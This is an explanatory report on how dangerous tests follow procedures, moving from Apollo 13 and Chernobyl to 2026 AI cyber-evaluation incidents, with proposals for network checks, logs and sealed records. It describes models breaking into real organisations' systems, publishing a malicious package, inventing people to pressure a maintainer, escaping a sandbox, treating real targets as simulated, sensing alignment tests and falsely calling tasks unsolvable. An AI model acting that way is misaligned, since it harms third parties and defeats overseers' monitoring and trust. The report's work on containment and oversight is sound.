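In April 1970 an oxygen tank failed on Apollo 13 and forced NASA to abandon the planned Moon landing. The *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970) traced the failure to work on the ground that March. During a countdown rehearsal, crews filled the spacecraft's two oxygen tanks and then tried to empty each to about half. Tank 1 drained normally, but tank 2 stayed 92 per cent full, probably because a tube inside it had come out of place.

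When further attempts failed, the crews switched on the tank's heaters to boil off the oxygen and ran them for about eight hours. Switches inside the tank should have cut off the heaters at about 27 °C, but they were designed for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply, and the launch site's equipment supplied 65 volts. When the switches started to open at that voltage, an electric arc welded them shut, so the heaters stayed on. Parts of the heater assembly probably reached about 540 °C and damaged the insulation on nearby wires. About 56 hours into the flight, the astronauts turned on the tank's fans, and the damaged wires most likely short-circuited and started a fire.

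The switches were the wrong type because change control failed. In 1965 the company building the spacecraft changed the heater specification to allow for 65 volts, but the tank's manufacturer did not change the switches. Nobody noticed the mismatch in later reviews, and no test made the switches open at the higher voltage. In normal use they stayed cool and closed, so the fault had no effect until the crews emptied the tank in an unusual way.

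Officials from NASA and the two companies reviewed and approved the procedure before the flight, but their approval gave little protection because many of them did not know how long the heaters had been on. The heater current would have shown that the switches had failed to open, but nobody checked it for that purpose.

The Board concluded that the improvised procedure "almost certainly set the stage for the accident". An unusual step can expose a fault that normal use never reveals. With the right switches, the same improvisation would probably have done no harm. Crews filled the tank again before launch and it worked for more than two days in space, so later success does not prove that a step was harmless. The written procedure could not empty this tank, so the case is not evidence that following it would have been enough. Replacing the shelf that held the tanks would have taken at least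 45 hours and might have damaged other equipment.

### The test at Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running until the emergency generators took over. The test plan called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by an international group of nuclear safety experts, describes how far conditions had drifted from the plan by the time the test began.

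At 2 p.m. on 25 April, staff disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. The regional electricity controller then asked the plant to keep generating, which delayed the test by about nine hours, and the reactor ran with the system disconnected. INSAG-7 found that this did not affect the accident, but the disconnection is an example of a step that was safe only if the next one followed soon after.

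Shortly after midnight, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to about 200, partly because xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. They had withdrawn most of the control rods to compensate, leaving fewer in the core than the rules required. They went ahead with the test anyway. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods moved back in, but a design flaw caused this to increase the reaction in the lower part of the core at first. The design also made the reaction speed up as cooling water turned to steam, and within seconds the power surged out of control.

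The same group's 1986 report had mostly blamed the operators, but INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design. It also corrected the earlier claim that the rules prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, because no such rule existed. The designers had known about the flaw in the control rods since 1983, but the operators did not know that the shutdown button could increase the reactor's power. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It said staff should stop a test that cannot proceed as planned and assess any change through a process prepared in advance.

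The planned power was therefore a condition of the test even though no general rule required it. The operators had a reason to stop even without knowing about the flaw, because they were far outside the plan's power range. The accident cannot show that the test would have been safe at 700 megawatts, and better discipline would not have fixed the reactor. Neither Chernobyl nor Apollo 13 is evidence of how often improvised steps cause harm, because investigators studied these cases after a disaster and nobody counts the improvised steps that go well.

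### How nuclear workers follow a procedure

Nuclear plants commonly sort their procedures by how closely workers must follow the written steps. For "continuous use" procedures, workers keep the document open, read each step before doing it, and complete the steps in order. For "reference use" procedures, they may do several steps from memory and check the document periodically. "Information use" procedures cover familiar work with less serious consequences, and workers don't need to have them at hand.

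The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes a common way for workers to keep their place in a procedure. They circle the number of a step before starting it and draw a line through the circle when the step is complete. If a phone call interrupts the work, a circle without a line shows which step is unfinished. A worker who marks several steps together at the end has to rely on memory, which the marks are meant to avoid.

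Workers also learn to stop when they cannot carry out a step as written, or when it gives an unexpected result. They put the equipment in a safe state and tell a supervisor, and work resumes after someone has resolved the problem or changed the procedure. In an emergency, however, the American regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions if immediate action is needed to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the rules is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first.

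An AI evaluator could treat the freeze, the environment checks and the final run as continuous use, and apply much looser rules to tuning, since nobody can write down each step of a search beforehand. Software can mark off some of the steps, and the program that launches the tasks could block each task until the log contains a completed check for its machine.

After the outage on day two, the team in the example would stop at the environment check and ask for an amendment. Each machine only has to be checked before its own run, so the team could check the first 15 of the 50 machines, start those tasks, and check the rest while those tasks run. That would recover much of the lost day. If the team still ran out of time, it would have to either ask the developer for another day or report on fewer tasks and restate the threshold before anyone saw the score.

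## How do evaluators check that the test setup matches the procedure?

Target machines can be connected to the internet even when everyone has signed a protocol that lists them as offline, so someone has to try to connect from those machines. In several cyber evaluations in 2026, nobody discovered in time that the machines were online, and the models under test broke into the systems of real organisations.

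### An open connection that neither company knew about

Irregular, an outside evaluator, builds some of Anthropic's cyber evaluations and helps run them. The tasks in question were capture-the-flag exercises like the 50 in the ten-day test. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access and, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew.

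Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had got out of a test environment. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

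Stopping on suspicion, a day before the facts were clear, was sensible. The timing of the notice to Irregular is harder to judge. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also operated the environments behind separate disclosures by Meta and OpenAI, so a fault at Irregular could affect other developers' tests. Nothing public suggests that anyone was harmed between 23 and 27 July. Still, an evaluator with several clients should probably be told of a suspected fault on the day of the halt.

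The review covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six came from one evaluation, whose fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the registry removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

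A model went on to attack someone in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate of faulty setups, because it counts only the runs that led to an attack. It does suggest that spot checks are a poor way to find this kind of fault. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. In the evaluation that led to four of the attacks, the model's machine had a direct connection to the internet, which evaluators would have found by trying to connect once before the first run.

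Even the full review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked them. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, therefore added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, three months before the April case previously thought to be the earliest. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

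### Could the models have noticed?

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had been misinformed, and most wrote in their reasoning that the systems they reached were simulated. By September Anthropic thought it had taken those statements too much at face value. Its researchers had shown Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the model labelled 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident it had clearly identified about 1 per cent as real in its reasoning. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that isolation from the internet would have prevented them.

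An evaluator therefore can't rely on the model to detect a faulty setup and stop. The research model did stop, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Between July and September, Anthropic revised both the number of incidents and its explanation of them, which makes an outside account more valuable. METR has agreed to provide one. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR appears not to have published its findings yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

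### What the two companies had agreed

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was available by mistake. Johnson (2026) covered this account on 17 August in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular focuses on the evaluation whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Its staff usually check that an invented name is unused, but this domain was obscure and they missed it. The prompt gave the model the internal addresses where it should find its target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed within them. In the rest, it usually went outside them late in the run, often after hundreds of steps.

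The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations across several models. Nobody can inspect each environment by hand in that time, so any check has to be automatic.

The two accounts differ on the number of scenarios involved: Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic states that its three incidents involved three different ones. The cause is also unclear, because Anthropic calls it both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" between the companies. If an engineer had set up the network wrongly, comparing the machines with the approved design would have revealed the error. If the companies understood the design differently, each could have checked the machines against its own version. Irregular might then have found nothing wrong, since it considers controlled internet access critical for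 some realistic tests. Neither company has published a document from before the tests that specified whether the network should be open. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with its customers, so the earlier process probably left some of these details unclear.

### When the procedure permits the connection

While Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software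 project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the monitoring was not designed to follow the test, and the first unsanctioned actions had happened up to three days earlier.

A check would have found that the network matched the procedure. The models needed internet access to download tools, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The main fault was therefore in the procedure. AISI also had not told the models to leave other people's systems alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

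The setup was also faulty in some runs, where an incorrect task prompt led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI has good reason to think that near-impossible tasks encourage models to look for illegitimate solutions, but in other runs a model went outside those limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, adds that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected, or about one in five. This rate is not comparable with the one in 23,500 figure, because the UK runs all used one difficult challenge with an open internet connection. The same post confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. In its own follow-up that day, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must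 prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### When the model breaks the barrier

In OpenAI's case, the test environment was closed at the start. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, several models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack over several days in which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

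The three cases had similar consequences but require different remedies. At Anthropic and Irregular, the setup differed from what the prompt stated, so someone needed to examine the machines. At AISI, the setup mostly followed the procedure, but the procedure allowed too much, so someone needed to question the procedure itself. At OpenAI, the models changed the test conditions after the test had begun, so the barrier needed to be stronger and checked continually. Only OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), though people often call all three cases "sandbox escapes". The Claude models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open, and AISI had given its models permission to use theirs.

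### What Anthropic changed by the end of August

After the incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to introduce live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

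In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, the company concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had both kinds of cyber evaluation running again by then, with new requirements for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. The only outside connection leads to the model itself, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
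- Before the test, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that each task can be solved in principle.
- The prompt specifies which systems and actions are in scope. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
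- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

Confirming that a task can be solved matters for safety as well as for accurate scoring. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the model started looking elsewhere after it failed to reach its simulated target.

The change in wording also makes sense, because a false statement about the environment gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. But a written limit doesn't reliably keep a model within scope. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to stay within scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted 1,881 actions. An instruction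 in the original prompt may work better than one inserted during an attack, but the experiment doesn't justify relying on it alone.

Monitors can also fail. One that Anthropic used to review transcripts after the fact would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. The company reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

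Faulty setups do not seem to be rare. When Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system. It has not published how many it found, or how often its partners' checks now fail.

### A readiness review for the ten-day test

NASA holds a test readiness review before a major test. Under its systems engineering guidance, reviewers should confirm that the item under test, the facility, the staff and the written procedures are all ready, that everyone has agreed on the exact configuration, and that known faults have been dealt with. The test begins only after the reviewers agree. They check the facility as closely as the spacecraft part, whereas AI evaluators have tended to put more effort into the tasks and the model than into the network around them.

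A person or a program should have tried each item in a readiness review and recorded the result, because reviewing documents alone would not be enough. Officials approved the improvised procedure before Apollo 13 although nobody had tested the heater switches at the higher voltage.

For the ten-day test, the review would take place on day two and start by checking that the network is closed. A script on each target machine, and on the machine where the model types its commands, tries to contact an outside server that the evaluator controls. Every attempt must fail, and the server's log should show that nothing arrived. The script must also reach an address that should be available, because otherwise a broken script would look the same as a closed network.

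A script that tests whether the network is closed needs to run from every machine the model might reach and with every account it might obtain. Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into its run, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. A script that tested only the model's first machine could have missed this route. Having the model probe the sandbox, as Anthropic now requires, may reveal other routes the designers overlooked.

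The evaluator next compares the live configuration with the approved one, including the network rules, prompts, tools, model version and safeguards. The evaluator should read the live settings from the running system. A manifest of file hashes, as in *EnvOS*, is not enough, because a network rule in a hosting company's settings could change without altering any of the evaluator's files.

The developer and the evaluator both sign one page that specifies whether the model has internet access and, if so, why the test needs it and what the model may do with it. They should sign the intended configuration on day one and the results of the checks on day two, since comparing the two is useful only if both sides have approved the same thing.

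The team repeats the checks after every change, such as the midnight repair of the harness or the new checkpoint on day six. It should also repeat them before each round of runs, because a setup can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. An invented company name that was unused in January may belong to a real website by June, so Irregular now plans to check names again before each run.

The table shows which of these checks would probably have caught each failure.

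| Check | Anthropic and Irregular: open by mistake | AISI: open by design | OpenAI: barrier broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection attempt that must fail | Yes, if tried from every machine and account within the model's reach | No, because the connection was supposed to work | No, because the environment was closed at the start |
| Live configuration compared with the approved one | Yes, if the approved version specified a closed network | Faulty task prompts, yes; open access, no | No, if done only before the run |
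| Sign-off by developer and evaluator | Probably, if the form asked about internet access | Perhaps, if someone had to justify the access | No |
| Repeat check after every change | Only if a later change had opened the connection | Only if a later change had introduced the faulty prompts | No, because no person had made a change |

The sign-off is the only check that might have stopped AISI's open internet connection, but its chance of doing so was not very good. Open access was common practice in such tests, so the second person might well have signed. AISI has since decided that staff must actively justify internet access for each test. Someone therefore has to consider the question each time, but their judgment still depends on how well they understand what the newest models can do.

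None of the four would have caught OpenAI's failure beforehand, because nobody can write a check for a flaw they don't know about. Supervised probing might have found it, and a second sandbox around the first might have contained the models after they escaped the first. The team could also repeat the connection attempt every few minutes during the run, but the models might have opened a route that the script does not try, or tampered with the script. Monitoring traffic at the network's outer edge from a machine the models cannot reach would be more reliable, although it may detect an escape only after the escape has begun.

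Regular checks also limit how much work a team has to throw away. Suppose a check passes at 9 a.m. on day six and fails at noon. The team stops the run, closes the internet connection and treats every task that ran after 9 a.m. as suspect. That includes tasks the model failed, because a model with internet access may have looked up a solution or wasted time on the wrong target. The tasks that finished before 9 a.m. are probably sound, and the team has three hours of transcripts to search for damage outside the test.

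## What records let an outsider check how a test was run?

If a connection check fails at noon, a team can keep the results of tasks that finished before 9 a.m. only if it recorded when each task ran. An outsider checking the whole test needs many more records, because some faults show up only in records that seemed unimportant at the time. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for testing AI agents. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, and they could not have found it from the scores.

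### What to keep from each run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers average scores insufficient and wants evaluators to keep full logs. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK institute, CAISI and METR, describe the background that a reader needs to interpret those logs. The two documents together give roughly this list:

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
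|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Whether all 50 tasks ran on the agreed checkpoint, and which company hosted it |
| Code commit (the identifier of a saved version of the software) | Which harness ran each task |
| Settings | How many attempts, tokens and tools the model had |
| Prompts | What the model knew about the task and its limits |
| Full transcripts | What the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back |
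| Judge logs | Why a scoring model accepted or rejected an answer |
| Run tag | Whether this was a debugging, tuning or final run |

The provider matters because the same model can give different results when two companies host it at different numerical precision or with different limits on input length. A commit covers only the edits saved to the code's version history, so the program that launches the tests should not start while any edits are uncommitted.

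An evaluator can't recreate a lost transcript by running the task again. According to the Network, a model's output varies even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, partly because of how the provider groups requests. Summaries are a poor substitute for transcripts. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking tasks and found that the models were often refusing. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few of the refusals, because models refused in many ways. Some gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable.

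The model's reasoning is also worth keeping, where the developer makes it available. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

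Judge logs matter because scoring models also make mistakes. When Dubois and colleagues used a model to look for refusals, it sometimes continued the hacking task in the transcript instead of classifying the transcript. In the ten-day test, a simple program can compare flags, but the team might still use a model to look for cheating. A reader would need that model's prompt, version and explanations to check its conclusions.

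*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts records by whether they came from the tasks, the software around the model (the harness) or the model itself, which helps trace a failure to its cause. For example, if the end of a network scan is missing from what the model received, the fault is in the harness, even though the task failed because of what the model did next.

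### What the software saves, and what it leaves out

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, automatically writes a log for every evaluation, even one that crashes or is interrupted. The log contains the model's name, the plan, the settings, each task's input and output, the scores and any errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* says users can also see which version of the code ran.

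The institute also relies on these logs when it accepts tests from others. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires anyone who submits a test to include an Inspect log showing that a person or a leading model can complete at least one task in it. It also recommends fixing the version of all software on the test machines, because an outsider who rebuilds a machine a year later may otherwise get newer software that no longer has the weakness the model was supposed to exploit.

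By default, Inspect keeps the raw messages to and from the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that return an error. Those records are enough to confirm that the connection works when testing starts, but they would not help much if the provider changed something the next day. Inspect has an option to save every call, and a release test should use it.

Retries can also confuse a reader. When someone resumes an interrupted evaluation, Inspect creates a new log, keeps the old one and tries to reuse the finished tasks. If the engineer had stopped the cyber test at midnight, repaired the harness and resumed, the new log could contain 20 results from the old harness and 30 from the new one, and a reader would need both logs to notice.

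Even from perfect logs, an outsider could learn only that the harness changed after task 20, not why the engineer changed it, who approved the change, or whether anyone had already seen the score. Inspect keeps a history of later edits to a run's tags and metadata, and has functions for correcting scores. But a team can also use a few lines of code to open a log on its own computers, change it and save it over the original, so the log is not protected against unrecorded edits.

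Records of discarded runs are the easiest to lose. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, which is normal practice, and checked that each combination of test and model had the same number of samples. Yet their final 1,247 transcripts can't be divided equally among the four models, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. This hardly matters in an example meant to teach a method, but in a pre-release test the missing runs might be the ones in which the model succeeded.

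A numbered register would help an outsider notice missing runs. The launch program gives each run the next number before the first task starts, and a run that the team stops or discards keeps its number, with a line explaining why. If the report covers runs 1 to 46 and the archive has no run 41, a reader can ask for it. Someone could still launch a run outside the program, but the developer's servers would record its requests to the model, and an auditor could compare those records with the register.

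### A completed deviation record

People have to supply the reasons and approvals. The record below is for the midnight repair, assuming that the protocol required the model to be shown the full output of every command. The team later reran the first 20 tasks, and the model solved five.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Fault noticed at 23:40 on day five. Harness changed at midnight. Record opened at 00:10. |
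| Step | Final run, after task 20 of 50 |
| What happened | Harness 1.0.0 cut off the output of long commands. The engineer removed the limit (harness 1.0.1) and let the run continue without approval. |
| Who noticed | The engineer, while reading a transcript |
| Had anyone seen results? | Yes. The engineer had read six transcripts, all failures. Nobody had added up the score. |
| Tasks affected | 1 to 20 (output cut off) and 21 to 35 (repair not yet approved) |
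| Decision | Keep the repair. Rerun tasks 1 to 20, including the one the model solved. Report both scores and use the second for the threshold. |
| Approver | Repair: evaluation lead, 09:00 on day six, from task 36 onward. Rerun and choice of score: reviewer outside the team, 10:15 on day six, without seeing any scores. |
| Effect on the result | First score: 9 out of 50 (1 of 20 on the old harness, 8 of 30 on the new one). After the rerun: 13 out of 50. |

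The repair raised the model's score from below the threshold of ten to above it, so an outsider could see from this record why the developer had to add safeguards. The record also shows that the reviewer chose which score to use before the rerun, when nobody could know that the choice would matter.

The engineer can fill in the first five fields in a few minutes during the night. The list of affected tasks has to wait until the lead approves the repair in the morning, and the effect on the result can only be added after the rerun. The software should save each entry with its own time, so that nobody can rewrite the reason after learning the new score. A reader can check the times, harness versions and scores against the logs. It is harder to confirm whether anyone had seen results, though a system that records who opens each transcript would at least show that the engineer had opened six.

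### What developers and evaluators publish

Very little of this detail reaches the public. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and research groups. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the safeguards in use, the number of runs and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. It has 28 criteria, or 23 when alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, are counted only once.

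*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 23 criteria. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full description of the elicitation, or the findings that would have changed the conclusion. Individual tests were less well documented than these combined figures suggest. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

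In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test. It mentioned that the models had to pick a single correct answer, but not how this might affect the result. SecureBio, which wrote the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader of the original report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

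All three scorers had helped to write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but acknowledge that other people might score some items differently. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and came from companies that already published more than most, so the scores don't show how well developers report today. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish how a test was run, because the checklist doesn't cover changes during testing or discarded runs.

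A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary benchmark results, most of which have nothing to do with release decisions. Its public tool combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In the survey, 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the run were missing every time. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers filled in none of the basic fields, and the outsiders filled in an average of 16.6 per cent of them.

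The typical benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the expected documentation, or about three of 28 fields. Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere, since the tool draws on leaderboards and converted data and could count a setting as missing if it is described only in a PDF. But the gaps make it hard to resolve disagreements between reported scores. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5 per cent, the threshold Reuel and colleagues use for a notable difference.

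The cards do not cover changes made during a run. Reuel and colleagues include only items that evaluators are likely to publish, and leave such changes to linked documents such as preregistrations. None of the 635 benchmarks has a link to a preregistration, so in practice a reader of the cards has nowhere to find these changes.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is aimed more directly at outside tests of new models. It asks reports to disclose:

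- the claim that the test is meant to support
- what the tasks contain
- the system tested, including its tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, meaning the turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the elicitation methods
- the checks for cheating, refusals and other problems, and how they affected the score

The token budget alone can change a result considerably. OpenAI cites a cyber test in which the AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens and performance improved by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Under the playbook, evaluators should also explain which successes they disqualified and why, which would cover the disputes over cheating in METR's tests. They should describe changes to the harness between evaluations, but the playbook does not mention changes partway through one. All six disclosures are subject to security and confidentiality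 concerns.

### How drug laboratories keep records

Drug companies that keep electronic records for American regulators have to follow 21 CFR Part 11. Its central section, *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), applies where the people responsible for the records also control access to the computers. An evaluator's log server would usually qualify.

The software must record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. If the cyber team accepted a mistyped flag on day eight, both the old and new scores would stay visible. The company must keep this audit trail at least as long as the record itself. Only authorised people may sign or alter records, so an engineer could propose a repair but not approve it. The system must also enforce the order of steps where appropriate, as the launch program could for the environment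 checks.

Laboratories often summarise good record-keeping with the acronym ALCOA, whose five properties also make sense for an AI test:

| Property | Meaning | Counterpart in the cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A reader can tell who or what made the entry | Staff use personal accounts, and each transcript carries the model version |
| Legible | People can still read the record years later | The team keeps a plain-text copy of Inspect's logs, which are binary files by default |
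| Contemporaneous | Someone makes the entry when the event happens | The engineer opens the deviation record at 00:10, instead of on day eight from memory |
| Original | The first record, or an exact copy, survives | The raw transcript stays in the archive beside any cleaned-up version |
| Accurate | The entry is correct | The checkpoint in the log matches the developer's own records |

Regulators have since added other properties, including "complete", which for an AI test means keeping the failed and discarded runs. Accuracy is the hardest property to guarantee, because an audit trail can preserve a wrong entry intact. If the developer connects the wrong checkpoint under the right name, every log will contain the mistake.

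Part 11 was also written with human users in mind. An AI model that can run commands might delete or alter its own transcript, so the logs need to go to a machine the model cannot reach.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than most rules. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network notes that the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate both internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability, not a fault in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). Under the same chapter, developers keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They also record the key decisions in their risk assessment.

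The Code does not specifically mention individual deviations. A repair that moved the score from 9 to 13 would be hard to leave out of a detailed description, but a developer could reasonably omit the 15 tasks that ran before anyone signed. Developers' reports to the AI Office also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If five of the 50 transcripts came from a faulty machine, five random samples would have only about a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

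California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement covers only what the developer wrote and then removed, not transcripts or deviation records that were never part of the document. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly claimed a test had followed its protocol when it had not could therefore break the law, even though nothing required it to log the deviation.

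Both sets of duties apply to developers. An outside evaluator has to keep its own records only if a contract, its own policy or some other law requires it.

### Records that are too sensitive to publish

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Transcripts of a cyber test may contain working attacks, published tasks can end up in training data, and details of a harness may help competitors. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

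The evaluator can also make later tampering with the records detectable. At the end of each day, it computes a hash of that day's logs and deviation records together with the previous day's hash, and publishes the result. The published hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. If someone later changed an entry from day five, the hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match the published ones, and a reviewer who received the files a year afterwards could detect this in minutes.

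Short records need extra protection. A score out of 50 has only 51 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the record before hashing it and keeping the string with the sealed file. Hashes also cannot show that a record is complete. A team could seal the results of three runs and later open only the most convenient one, unless each hash is published with its run number from the register.

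Someone still has to read the sealed files. The reviewer should choose which transcripts to read after the evaluator has published the hashes, so that the team cannot alter the chosen ones unnoticed. If five of 50 transcripts are faulty, a random sample of ten has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has about a 93 per cent chance. For a test this small, the reviewer could read all 50.

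The reviewer's public statement should describe what they checked. "The reviewer compared all 50 transcripts with the run register and found one unreported deviation" is far more useful than a general assurance that the methods were sound. Developers such as OpenAI approve what outside testers publish, so their agreement with the reviewer should let them remove dangerous details from the statement but not a finding that records are missing.

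## Who watches a test, and who can stop it?

A reviewer who reads the sealed files a year later may find that the team broke its protocol, but by then the public will have been using the model for months. To prevent the breach, someone has to watch the test as it happens or have the power to stop it. Industries with a longer history of dangerous tests divide this work among four roles.

| Role | What this person does | When | Can work go on without them? |
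|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Watches a step and reports what happened | During the step | Yes |
| Holder of a hold point | Checks the conditions for a step and gives or refuses consent | Before the step | No |
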